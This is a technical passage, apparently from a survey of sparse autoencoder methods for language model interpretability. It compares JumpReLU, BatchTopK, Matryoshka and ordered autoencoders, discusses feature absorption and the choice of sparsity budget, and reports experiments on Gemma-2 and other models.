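Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, start from a weakness of ReLU. A latent for female names might score 3 on a name and 0.4 on an unrelated word whose direction overlaps with its own. ReLU lets the 0.4 through. Lowering the latent's offset by 0.4 would remove it, but would also reduce the 3 to 2.6, which is shrinkage again. JumpReLU removes the weak score and leaves the strong one unchanged:

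JumpReLU(s) = s if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

Each latent i has its own threshold θ_i. ProLU uses the same function, but JumpReLU autoencoders have a different loss and a different way of training the thresholds. The loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active latents, so λ is a fixed price for each one, however strongly it is active.

As with ProLU, a threshold has no usable gradient on any single input. Averaged over all inputs, however, the loss does change smoothly, because a slightly higher threshold switches the latent off on a small share of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that

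derivative of the average loss with respect to θ_i = (Δ_i − λ) p_i

Here p_i measures how densely the latent's scores lie around its threshold, and Δ_i is the average rise in squared error from switching the latent off on inputs that score at the threshold. Gradient descent raises the threshold when Δ_i is below λ and lowers it when Δ_i is above λ.

With perpendicular directions and exact scores, Δ_i equals θ_i², so every threshold settles at √λ, or 0.5 for λ = 0.25. But if a latent often scores 0.5 just because its direction overlaps with another latent's, switching it off there raises the reconstruction error by less than 0.25, so its threshold rises above 0.5. BatchTopK can't make this adjustment, because it uses the same threshold for every latent.

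During training, the method estimates Δ_i and p_i from the tokens whose scores fall within a small window around the threshold. A narrow window contains few tokens, so the estimates are noisy, but widening it makes them biased. A width of 0.001 worked well with inputs scaled to a mean square of 1. The penalty adjusts only the thresholds, and the encoder and decoder train on the squared error alone.

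On Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 latents, JumpReLU reconstructions preserved the model's predictions at least as well as top-K reconstructions at the same L0, and often slightly better. Five human raters found the latents of the two methods similarly interpretable. JumpReLU also needs no sorting and no auxiliary loss. Like top-K, it produced some latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens and tended to be harder to interpret, but these made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

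### JumpReLU or BatchTopK

Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error and did less harm to the model's predictions at all three values of k. On Gemma 2 2B, it had a lower error at every k but preserved predictions better only at k = 16. They trained the JumpReLU autoencoders themselves, using one window width for both language models, so more tuning might have changed the result. The evidence doesn't establish which method reconstructs better.

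BatchTopK is easier to set to a chosen L0 because the researcher picks k directly, whereas JumpReLU requires a search for the right λ. To match L0 values of 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues needed λ = 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma.

*SynthSAEBench* avoids the search by adjusting the penalty automatically during training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe another way to do this, using the penalty λ(L0/target − 1)², which pulls L0 towards a target. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this penalty with random noise added to the scores. With a target of 256, L0 fell to 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings and overshot the target by 30% at another. Top-K and BatchTopK kept their L0 by construction. L0 may drift much less in ordinary training, without the added noise.

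*SoftSAE* (2026) uses gradient descent to learn how many latents each input needs, instead of using a fixed budget. This takes more computation.

### Too small a budget mixes features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features present in an input, which they call the true L0. If the budget is smaller than this, the autoencoder can lower its squared error by learning directions that mix several features. The comparisons so far have instead treated L0 as a free choice, where a smaller budget only makes the reconstruction sparser and less accurate.

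In one example of a correct dictionary, latents 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂, and each feature has strength 1 when present. We then tilt latent 1 slightly, to f₁ + 0.1f₂ scaled to length 1, and tilt its encoder row the same way.

| Features present | Active latents | Error before tilt | Error after tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂ | 1 only, because the budget is full | 1 | 0.80 |
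| f₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| f₁ and f₂ | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.02 |

The tilt recovers part of the feature that the budget left out, but slightly increases the error on the other inputs. As the tilt shrinks, this added error shrinks faster than the gain, in proportion to the square of the tilt. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, however rarely inputs contain more than k features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for any number of perpendicular features, provided that some inputs exceed k. The correct dictionary is then not a local minimum, so gradient descent moves away from it.

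The condition applies to individual inputs, so how the budget is shared also matters. If inputs contain 2 to 20 features, with an average of 11, a per-token budget of 11 is too small for many of them, but a pooled budget with the same average can cover them all.

They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders on synthetic data with five features, an average of two of which were present in each sample. With L0 = 2, the autoencoder recovered all five. With L0 = 1.8, it moved away from the correct solution even when training started there. If the first feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four acquired a positive component of the first feature. A negative correlation gave a negative component, and no correlation gave no mixing.

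Negative mixing could affect a great many latents, because most concepts in language rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Their proof doesn't explain this result. In the proof, the tilt is always towards the missing feature, probably because the proof leaves out the learned offset. An offset can supply each feature's average value, so the tilt only has to correct for the feature being more or less common than average when the latent is active.

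A larger test had 50 features and a true L0 of 11, and the autoencoder learned all 50 correctly when its L0 was set to 11. Many latents were still correct at L0 = 18, but every latent was a mixture of features at L0 = 5. The trained dictionary there had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. A dictionary can therefore have lower error at a given L0 and still be worse, which weakens any ranking of top-K, BatchTopK and JumpReLU by reconstruction.

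When the budget is too large, several dictionaries are equally good, as in the parent-and-child example with k = 2, and training may settle on a wrong one. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which top-K recovered 98.4% of 128 known features at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a blog post that preceded *Sparse but Wrong*, recovered the correct dictionary in a model with 20 features by summing two losses, one with too large a budget and one with too small a budget. This was an early case of budget nesting.

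The damage from too small a budget is also harder to undo. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to the correct 11 during training, the autoencoder still learned the right features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. This is another reason to start with a large k and reduce it, as Makhzani and Frey did to prevent dead units.

### Choosing k for a language model

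Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of mixing. If many latents contain a little of the same feature, their decoder directions point partly the same way. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions, and in the synthetic tests this average was lowest at the true L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. They also trained classifiers on more than 100 tasks, using only a few latents for each, and these did best at an L0 of around 200. They estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma is 200 to 250. Bussmann and colleagues had compared methods on that layer at L0 values of 16, 32 and 64. Most of the public autoencoders that Chanin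 and Garriga-Alonso checked had an L0 below 100.

When L0 was too high, JumpReLU's classification scores fell less than BatchTopK's, perhaps because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold. In a BatchTopK autoencoder with L0 = 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, as if the single threshold were too low for some and too high for others. However, the difference could also be due to training, because these JumpReLU autoencoders followed a later Anthropic recipe in which the sparsity penalty trains the encoder and decoder as well as the thresholds. In the synthetic tests, the same recipe kept L0 close to the true value for a wide range of λ, so having to search for λ is less of a drawback.

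*The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a companion blog post, claims that only the true L0 is valid. The evidence from language models is less exact. In layer 5 of Gemma, the average similarity hardly changed over a wide range of L0 values above 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out budgets that are clearly wrong, especially ones that are too small. The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. When they used 25 latents for the 50 synthetic features, it fell from 11 to 7.6, and some mixing remained even at 7.6.

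The classification scores also warrant some caution. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the metrics in SAEBench, a widely used test suite for sparse autoencoders. Two metrics failed several checks, and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed. The tasks used to estimate the best L0 come from a different collection, but similar noise there would make neighbouring values of k hard to distinguish.

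## Matryoshka training: nesting the dictionary

With k = 2, the top-K loss was zero both for the readable dictionary A and for dictionary B, in which the "Lily" latent had absorbed part of the parent. Matryoshka training separates the two by adding reconstruction losses that each use only a prefix of the dictionary (the first m latents in a fixed numbering). An early latent for female names then has to fire on "Lily" as well, because some of these losses exclude the later "Lily" latent.

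Noa Nabeshima published the method in December 2024. A week later, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) described the same idea in the blog post *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. They had worked independently of Nabeshima and chosen the same name, after the Russian dolls that fit inside one another. The 2025 paper by Bussmann and colleagues combines the two projects.

### Matryoshka representation learning

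The name and the form of the loss come from *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), which is about embeddings, the lists of numbers a network produces from images or texts for search and classification. Short embeddings take less space to store and less computation to compare, but ordinary training spreads the information over the whole list, so truncating a long embedding loses a lot of accuracy.

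Their remedy is to train the short versions along with the long one. For an image network with 2,048-number embeddings, they computed the classification loss from the first 8 numbers, the first 16, the first 32 and so on up to all 2,048, and added the nine losses with equal weights:

L = Σ_m loss(W⁽ᵐ⁾ z₁…ₘ, y)

Here z₁…ₘ is the first m numbers of the embedding, y is the correct label, and W⁽ᵐ⁾ is a linear classifier for length m. Since each length is half the next, the number of losses grows logarithmically with the embedding size. An earlier method, nested dropout, ordered every coordinate. At each of the nine lengths, the shortened embedding classified images at least as accurately as a network trained separately for that length. Intermediate lengths also worked well, although no loss had trained them directly.

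Kusupati and colleagues also tested a variant that saves memory by sharing one classifier matrix across all lengths, with each length using only the first m columns. This variant is closer to the Matryoshka autoencoder, whose prefixes share one decoder matrix. But short embeddings are meant to save computation, while the autoencoder's short dictionaries are meant to change what the latents in the full dictionary represent.

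### The loss and the code

Let M be a list of prefix sizes, the largest of which is n, the full dictionary. The reconstruction from the first m latents is

x̂_m = b_pre + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_m w_m

and the loss is

L = Σ_{m in M} ‖x − x̂_m‖² + α L_aux

where L_aux is the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. If M contains only n, this is the ordinary loss. In their main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 latents and five prefixes, of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Their example code computes the loss in these steps:

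1. Compute the scores of all 65,536 latents with the usual encoder.
2. Apply BatchTopK once to the whole dictionary.
3. Start a running reconstruction that contains only the offset.
4. Add the contributions of latents 1 to 2,048 to the running reconstruction and record the squared error.
5. Add latents 2,049 to 6,144 and record the error again, then do the same for the remaining three groups.
6. Sum the five errors.

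The encoder and the selection run only once, and each latent's contribution enters the running total only once, so five nested autoencoders take much less compute than five separate ones. Bussmann and colleagues report that training took about 50% longer than for a standard autoencoder.

An early latent affects every error recorded after its group, so the number of loss terms that train a latent depends on its position:

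| Group | Latents | Number in group | Loss terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2,048 | 2,048 | 5 |
| 2 | 2,049 to 6,144 | 4,096 | 4 |
| 3 | 6,145 to 14,336 | 8,192 | 3 |
| 4 | 14,337 to 30,720 | 16,384 | 2 |
| 5 | 30,721 to 65,536 | 34,816 | 1 |

For an active latent i, the derivative of the loss with respect to its activation is −2 w_i · Σ(x − x̂_m), where the sum runs over the prefixes that contain the latent. A latent in group 5 therefore trains only on the full dictionary's reconstruction error, while a latent in group 1 trains on the sum of all five prefixes' errors. The first four of those errors include whatever the groups outside the prefix would have contributed.

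The three activations on "Lily" from the first example (4.0 for "female name", 1.5 for "subject of the sentence" and 0.5 for "start of a story") show how this affects the order. Suppose their directions are perpendicular, they reconstruct the input exactly, and each of three prefixes adds one latent. With the strongest latent first, the squared errors are 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5, then 0.25, then 0, for a total of 2.75. With the weakest first, they are 18.25, 16 and 0, for a total of 34.25. Under these assumptions, moving a latent one group later raises the average loss by its average squared activation. The loss is therefore lowest when latents that fire often or strongly are in early groups, and in practice early latents do fire more often.

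Because the selection in step 2 covers the whole dictionary, no prefix has its own quota of active latents. During training, a strong activation in group 5 can keep a latent in group 1 from being selected. At inference, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold, so no latent's activation depends on any other's. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda point out that one can then discard the later groups and run the rest as a smaller autoencoder.

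### Scoring the parent and the child

In the parent-and-child example, dictionary A contains p and c, dictionary B contains p and (p + c)/√2, and a fraction q of the inputs are "Lily" (p + c). The first prefix contains only the parent latent, and the second contains both latents. Only the "Lily" inputs produce any error.

| | Error of the one-latent prefix | Error of the full dictionary | Total |
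|---|---|---|---|
| A, k = 2 | q | 0 | q |
| B, k = 2 | 2q | 0 | 2q |
| A, k = 1 | q | q | 2q |
| B, k = 1 | 2q | 0 | 2q |

With k = 2, the parent latent in A fires on "Lily" and reconstructs p, so the prefix misses only c, for a squared error of 1. In B the parent latent does not fire on "Lily", so the prefix reconstructs nothing and its squared error is the squared length of p + c, which is 2. The full dictionaries still have no error, so the prefix term gives A the lower loss.

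The same term also penalizes partial absorption. When the degree of absorption is δ, the parent fires at 1 − δ, the prefix leaves δp + c unreconstructed, and the average total loss is q(1 + δ²). The plain top-K loss was flat along this path, but the nested loss rises towards B, so gradient descent moves towards A. The rise is slow at first: an absorption of 0.1 adds only 1% to the loss.

With k = 1, the totals for A and B are equal. Only one latent can fire on "Lily", and the figure for A assumes that it is the parent p, although p and the child c have equal scores. The prefix of A then does as well as before, but the full dictionary can no longer use c. Dictionary B has a poor prefix reconstruction and a perfect full one. Any absorption breaks the tie, because it makes the child's activation larger than the parent's, so the selection keeps the child. The total is then q(2 + (1 − δ)²), which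 falls from just under 3q to 2q as absorption becomes complete, so gradient descent leads to B.

Nesting the dictionary therefore helps only if the budget has room for both the parent and the child. Suppose it lacks room on only some inputs, with other concepts filling the budget and pushing out c on a share s of the "Lily" inputs. The extra loss is then q + qs for dictionary A and 2q for B. A's loss is still lower, but the gap shrinks as s grows.

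With more prefixes, the result also depends on how many of them separate the parent from the child. Take the five prefixes of the main experiment, with the parent in group 1:

| Position of the child | A and B, k = 2 | A and B, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 5 | 4q and 8q | 5q and 8q |
| Group 2 | q and 2q | 5q and 2q |
| Group 1 | 0 and 0 | 5q and 0 |

If the child is in group 5, four prefixes contain the parent but not the child, and A has the lower loss even when the budget is full, provided the selection keeps the parent. If the child is in group 2, only one prefix does, and A has the lower loss only if the budget has room to spare. If both latents are in the same group, every prefix contains both or neither, so nesting gives no protection.

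So far the parent has always come first, but the autoencoder has to learn that order during training. If (p + c)/√2 came first, the one-latent prefix would reconstruct every "Lily" exactly and miss every other female name, for a loss of 1 − q. That is less than A's loss of q once "Lily" makes up more than half of all cases. If c had strength 2 instead of 1, A's loss would be 4q, and a share above one fifth would be enough. A single name among many is unlikely to reach such a share, but a concept that usually occurs in one strong, specific form could still be absorbed.

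The example also compares only two dictionaries. The prefix error can fall below q if the parent direction includes a little of c, an effect called feature hedging.

### A tree of features and a children's-story model

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with 20 features arranged in a tree. A child feature could occur only when its parent did, with a fixed probability for each branch. Every feature had its own direction in a 20-dimensional space, and each input was the sum of the directions of the features present. They trained two autoencoders with 20 latents each, one standard and one Matryoshka, for 40,000 steps.

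Both used ReLU and an L1 penalty. A controller adjusted the penalty to aim for the true average of 1.23 features per input. The Matryoshka version computed the squared error and the penalty for ten prefixes in each batch. It drew their lengths at random, favouring short ones, but always included the full dictionary.

In the standard autoencoder, as in dictionary B, the parent latents did not fire when one of their children did. In the Matryoshka autoencoder, the parents still fired alongside their children, and each decoder direction closely matched one true feature, with small overlaps with others. Every batch used 10 of the 20 possible prefix lengths, so almost any parent would often have appeared in a prefix without its children. This is close to a best case, because five fixed prefixes in a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents separate far fewer parent-child pairs.

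The second test used the four-layer model trained on children's stories, where the "female" latent of a 1,000-latent autoencoder had stopped firing on "Lily". A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had a latent that fired on female words in general, including "Lily" and "Sue". It also had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and a latent for female names that had no holes. We would expect an ordinary autoencoder with a dictionary 25 times as large to have more holes. Bussmann and colleagues show two other latents from this dictionary, one for adjectives that mean "small" and one for nouns that name a story's setting.

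In another hierarchy, a latent for the names of sports teams fired together with narrower latents, such as one for team rankings and one for headlines that mention teams. These selected examples show that general and specific latents can coexist in one dictionary, but not how often this happens.

### The Gemma-2-2B study

For a broader measurement, Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with average L0s of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each had 65,536 latents and trained on 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. They compared these with SAEBench's existing autoencoders of six other kinds: ReLU, top-K, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU and P-annealing, which gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. The Matryoshka runs used the same data order and training settings as these baselines.

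At L0 = 40, the comparison with BatchTopK came out as follows:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The absorption rate comes from the first-letter task of Chanin and colleagues. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors finds the direction for a feature such as "starts with S", and a search then finds the main latents for that letter. The rate is the share of tokens starting with that letter on which the main latents fail to fire fully while another latent supplies the missing part of the direction. A first-letter latent in the BatchTopK autoencoder missed about half of its tokens this way, compared with one in twenty for the Matryoshka autoencoder.

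The second row measures splitting. The test trains a classifier on a letter's best latent, then on its best two, and so on. A letter counts as split if one more latent raises the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by more than 0.03.

The earlier experiment by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda gives a partial check on these figures. It used layer 8 of the same model, 36,864 latents and an average L0 of 32. Matryoshka's absorption rate stayed at about 0.03 as the dictionary grew, while BatchTopK's rose to about 0.29. The effect is so large in both layers that noise is unlikely to explain it. But both measurements rely on first letters, which may not represent hierarchies of meaning such as "female name" and "Lily".

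Matryoshka training makes reconstruction slightly worse. Variance explained falls from 72% to 70%, which raises the unexplained part from 28% to 30%, or by about a fourteenth. Bussmann and colleagues expected this, because absorption is an efficient way to use a limited budget. At larger L0 values, the language model predicted text about as well from Matryoshka reconstructions as from the others. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the Matryoshka latents capture more of what the model uses, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

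Bussmann, Leask and Nanda compared each prefix with a separately trained BatchTopK autoencoder of the same size and sparsity, and the separate autoencoder reconstructed better at every size. The gap in the language model's predictions narrowed as the prefix grew, and the two were similar at the largest sizes. Kusupati and colleagues had found that shortened embeddings did no worse than separately trained ones.

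#### Shared directions

Absorption and composition both affect the decoder, because a latent that stands for several concepts points partly along the direction of each. The average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary was considerably lower for Matryoshka than for the other autoencoders. Bussmann and colleagues also trained a second set of autoencoders on the decoder directions, as in the "Einstein" example. These had a quarter as many latents as the original dictionary and used an average of four per direction. For the largest dictionary, they explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK's directions and 42% in Matryoshka's, which suggests that Matryoshka latents have fewer parts in common.

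#### Finding and removing concepts

Bussmann and colleagues tested how well single latents could detect concepts in 35 yes-or-no classification tasks about professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. Matryoshka scored higher than BatchTopK at every L0, and highest of all the methods at low L0.

The December 2024 results on such tasks were mixed, and scores sometimes fell as Bussmann, Leask and Nanda added groups. They had expected scores to rise, since a longer prefix contains all the latents of a shorter one. The drops led them to suspect that the test doesn't always pick the best latents.

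Two further tests switch off latents and measure the effect. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example to recognise professions in texts where all the nurses are women. The researchers switch off the latents that encode gender. If the classifier then recognises professions better, the autoencoder had separated gender from profession. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents for one category and checks whether only that category's classifier gets worse. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka clearly outperformed all six alternatives on both tests.

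We would expect this from the parent-and-child example. In dictionary A, switching off one latent removes "female name", but in dictionary B every "Lily" would still keep its share of the direction p.

#### Explanations written by a language model

On an automatic test of readability, however, Matryoshka latents scored about the same as BatchTopK latents and higher than those of many other methods. In this test, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, described each of 1,000 latents from example texts and then used the description to predict where the latent would fire.

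In the December 2024 experiment, the early groups scored slightly higher than comparable BatchTopK latents and the later groups slightly lower. All the scores were between 0.84 and 0.88, so Bussmann, Leask and Nanda acknowledge that the pattern may be noise. This kind of test, like the monosemanticity score, can also fail to detect absorption, because a few missing cases such as "Lily" hardly change the score.

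#### Larger dictionaries and board games

The advantage mattered more in larger dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka autoencoders with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. On almost all measures, the Matryoshka autoencoders' scores improved or held steady with size, while those of other methods often declined. Absorption gets worse as ordinary autoencoders get wider, so the prefix losses have more of it to prevent.

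Matryoshka autoencoders showed no advantage on models trained only to play chess or Othello, where researchers know many of the relevant concepts in advance, such as which piece stands on which square. One score measures how well the latents match a list of such concepts, and another measures how well the whole board can be reconstructed from the latents. Matryoshka autoencoders did about as well as ReLU, P-annealing, Gated and top-K autoencoders up to an L0 of about 150, and slightly worse at higher L0.

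Bussmann and colleagues think the decline may come from the chess model's small size, since 150 active latents is a lot for internal vectors with only 512 dimensions. That doesn't explain why there was no gain at lower L0. Board positions may contain fewer parent-child pairs than language does, or the two scores may not be sensitive to them. The other tests mostly used a single language model, so the chess result is a reason not to assume that the gains carry over to every kind of network.

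### Changing the design

Bussmann and colleagues varied four parts of the method on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with shorter training runs of 200 million tokens. Most of these tests used the 65,536-latent dictionary, where the differences were clearest.

#### Loss weights

The standard loss weights every prefix equally. An alternative weights each prefix by the number of latents it adds to the previous one, so prefixes containing 25%, 50% and 100% of the dictionary get weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 instead of a third each. The alternative preserved the language model's predictions better than equal weights did, and about as well as BatchTopK, but it did worse than equal weights on absorption and spurious correlation removal.

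The parent-and-child example shows one reason for this. If the parent is in the first group and the child is in the last, only the two shorter prefixes penalise absorption, and their combined weight falls from 0.67 to 0.5. With k = 1, B's total drops from 1.33q to q while A's stays at q, so the readable dictionary's lead becomes a tie.

Bussmann and colleagues kept the equal weights. In their longer training runs, the gap in predictions had closed at larger L0 values, so they saw little benefit in accepting higher absorption.

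#### Stopped gradients

In the standard method, the errors of the longer prefixes also change the early latents. The researchers tried to block this by treating the running reconstruction as a constant before adding each new group. Group 1 then trains only on the first prefix's error, and each later group trains only on what the earlier groups failed to reconstruct.

In the parent-and-child example, this stops the full dictionary's error from influencing the parent, so training no longer pushes the parent to leave anything to the child. Absorption improved at low L0, but predictions, single-latent classification and spurious correlation removal all got worse, and Bussmann and colleagues did not pursue the variant. A commenter on the December 2024 post had tried the same change and found that it made the later latents much less interpretable. One plausible reason is that early latents can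 no longer adjust to work well with later ones, so the later groups have to correct the early latents' errors.

#### Number of groups

A version with three groups preserved the language model's predictions better than the standard five, but had more absorption and was worse at removing spurious correlations. It behaved like a compromise between the five-group version and BatchTopK. A version with ten groups had slightly less absorption than the standard five, but preserved predictions much less well and had lower automatic interpretability scores.

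The group sizes changed along with the number of groups. For 65,536 latents, the smallest prefix has 8,192 latents with three groups, 2,048 with five and 384 with ten. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra losses or the very small first prefix caused the damage. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the exact number of groups isn't critical and that five is a reasonable balance.

*A bunch of matryoshka saes* describes a later public release of autoencoders for every layer of the residual stream in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-1B. The prefixes have 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The first two are deliberately much smaller than the number of dimensions in the model's vectors, so that researchers can study the most frequent concepts by looking at the first few hundred latents. The training settings were largely untuned, so these autoencoders provide little evidence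 about which prefix sizes work best.

Another possible change is to give each group its own budget. Bussmann and colleagues list this as unexplored and suggest that it could give finer control over how general or specific the latents are. It would reserve places for the early latents that strong activations in later groups could not take.

#### Fixed and random prefixes

Nabeshima's version drew new prefix lengths for every batch, while Bussmann, Leask and Nanda fixed them in advance. If a parent and child fall in the same fixed group, no loss term separates them. Random lengths sometimes put a boundary between them, though rarely if they are close together in the numbering.

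Bussmann, Leask and Nanda thought random lengths might have this advantage and also leave fewer settings to choose by hand. They expected fixed lengths to make training faster and more stable. The joint paper compared the two in dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, with three, five and ten prefixes per batch. Random lengths performed about as well as fixed ones on most measures and slightly worse on spurious correlation removal and single-latent classification. Bussmann and colleagues chose fixed lengths for the main study, partly because training with random ones is harder to spread over several processors.

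Nabeshima's version also reordered the latents during training, whereas Bussmann, Leask and Nanda left the order to gradient descent. Putting latents that fire often or strongly in early groups lowers the loss, so the loss already favours a useful order. The comment on the December 2024 post reports that omitting the reordering made little difference to the reconstruction error at a given L0.

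## Putting every latent in a fixed order

A Matryoshka autoencoder with five prefixes orders its groups of latents, but not the latents within each group. If each prefix is one latent longer than the last, every latent has its own place, and for any parent and child, at least one loss term includes one without the other. Two training runs with different random starting values might then also put their latents in the same order.

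### Nested dropout and principal components

Researchers first studied this kind of ordering in linear autoencoders, which have no ReLU, no selection step and fewer hidden units than input dimensions. With n hidden units, a linear autoencoder learns the n-dimensional subspace in which the data vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the same subspace and also gives it ordered axes. The first axis is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. Ordinary training doesn't find these axes, because the decoder can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden units, so the reconstruction stays the same.

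Rippel, Gelbart and Adams wanted codes that could be cut short for image retrieval and compression. At each training step, their method in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014) draws a random number b, keeps hidden units 1 to b and drops the rest. *σ-PCA* (2023) mentions a similar but more limited method, hierarchical PCA, which Scholz and Vigário published in 2002.

A two-dimensional example shows why truncation fixes the axes. The data has variance 4 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical axis, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The two decoder directions are perpendicular, have length 1 and are rotated by an angle t from the axes. Each unit's activation is the input's component along that unit's decoder direction.

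| Angle t | Error with both units | Error with unit 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 |
| 45° | 0 | 2.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 4 |

With both units, the reconstruction is perfect at every angle t, so the ordinary loss is the same for all of them. With unit 1 alone, the error is the variance perpendicular to its direction, 1 + 3 sin² t. If training sometimes drops unit 2, the average loss is lowest at t = 0, where unit 1 points along the direction of greatest variance and unit 2 along the other.

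Rippel and colleagues proved the general result for perpendicular directions of length 1, provided that every truncation has some chance of occurring. The optimum is then the principal components in order, apart from their signs. Their proof uses a special property of PCA: for every b, the first b components are the best possible choice of b directions, so the same ordered list is optimal for every truncation.

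*Eliminating the Invariance on the Loss Landscape of Linear Autoencoders* (Oftadeh, Shen and colleagues, 2020) replaced the random truncation with a sum of squared errors, one for each prefix length. It showed that the directions don't need to be perpendicular in advance. In the example, the one-unit error aligns unit 1 with the horizontal axis, and the two-unit error then makes unit 2 reconstruct exactly what unit 1 misses. Only the lengths of the decoder directions remain undetermined.

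Training can take a long time to reach this optimum. Rippel and colleagues drew b from a geometric distribution, which makes long prefixes rare. In one of their autoencoders, the 100th unit was included in only about 3 of every 100,000 draws. They addressed this with unit sweeping, which freezes each early unit once it has converged and continues training the later ones.

Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) found in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* that even without random draws, gradient descent finds the right subspace quickly but rotates the axes into place slowly. This is because rotating two neighbouring units changes only the error of the prefix that includes one but not the other, and only by an amount proportional to the difference between their variances.

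The ratio between the steepest and flattest curvature of the loss measures this difficulty. Bao and colleagues show that for n units the ratio is at least 8(n − 1)², or about 2,900 for 20 units and 134 million for 4,096. In their tests on synthetic data, autoencoders with many hidden units were still far from the right axes after 50,000 passes over the data. The problem barely shows in the reconstruction error.

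*PCAE* (2026) points out that these exact results don't extend to non-linear autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is non-linear and usually has more latents than input dimensions, so ordering its latents needs a separate justification.

### The Ordered Sparse Autoencoder

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, applied nested dropout to top-K autoencoders. Their loss is

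L = Σ_m p_m ‖x − x̂_m‖², for m = 1, 2, …, n

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents and the weights p_m are positive and sum to 1. As in Matryoshka training, the top-K selection runs once over the whole dictionary. The position of each latent is the same for every input, unlike in *Rank Ordered Autoencoders* (2016), which sorts the units by activation on each input.

The sum has thousands of terms for a large dictionary, but many are equal on any one input because the reconstruction changes only when the prefix grows to include another active latent. An input with 80 active latents has at most 81 different reconstructions. Wang and colleagues still list the extra computation needed for training as a limitation.

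In the parent-and-child example with k = 2, the readable dictionary A has a lower loss than the absorbed dictionary B wherever the two latents are in the order. If the parent is latent 10 and the child is latent 11, only the ten-latent prefix contains the parent without the child. With equal weights, that prefix has a weight of 1/n, so A's loss is lower by q/n. This margin is small unless the child comes much later than the parent.

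Early latents again train on more of the loss than late ones. With 100 latents and equal weights, the first latent is in every prefix, while the last is only in the full dictionary, which has 1% of the total weight. To keep the late latents from training too little, Wang and colleagues used a form of unit sweeping in their first synthetic experiment. After an initial period, they froze one more latent at regular intervals, whether or not it had converged, but still used the frozen latents in the reconstruction. They also lowered k gradually from the full dictionary size, which noticeably improved convergence.

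### Measuring stability and order

Wang and colleagues compare two dictionaries by pairing each direction in one with a different direction in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest average cosine similarity. This average is the stability. Orderedness is the Spearman rank correlation between the positions of the paired latents:

orderedness = 1 − 6 Σ (j − μ(j))² / (n(n² − 1))

where μ(j) is the position of latent j's partner. If two four-latent dictionaries differ only in that the first two latents have changed places, the squared differences add up to 2 and the orderedness is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Reversing the whole order gives −1. The stability is 1 in both cases, because the same directions are present.

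Two runs can have a high orderedness score even if they only roughly agree on the order of the latents. Suppose 100 latents fall into five equal groups, and both runs put the groups in the same order but order the latents randomly within each group. By our calculation, their expected orderedness is 0.96.

The pairing also lets researchers compare two runs without a fixed order. An order makes the comparison more convenient, but it doesn't help with a direction that has no counterpart in the other run. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Stability measures this agreement more directly than orderedness does.

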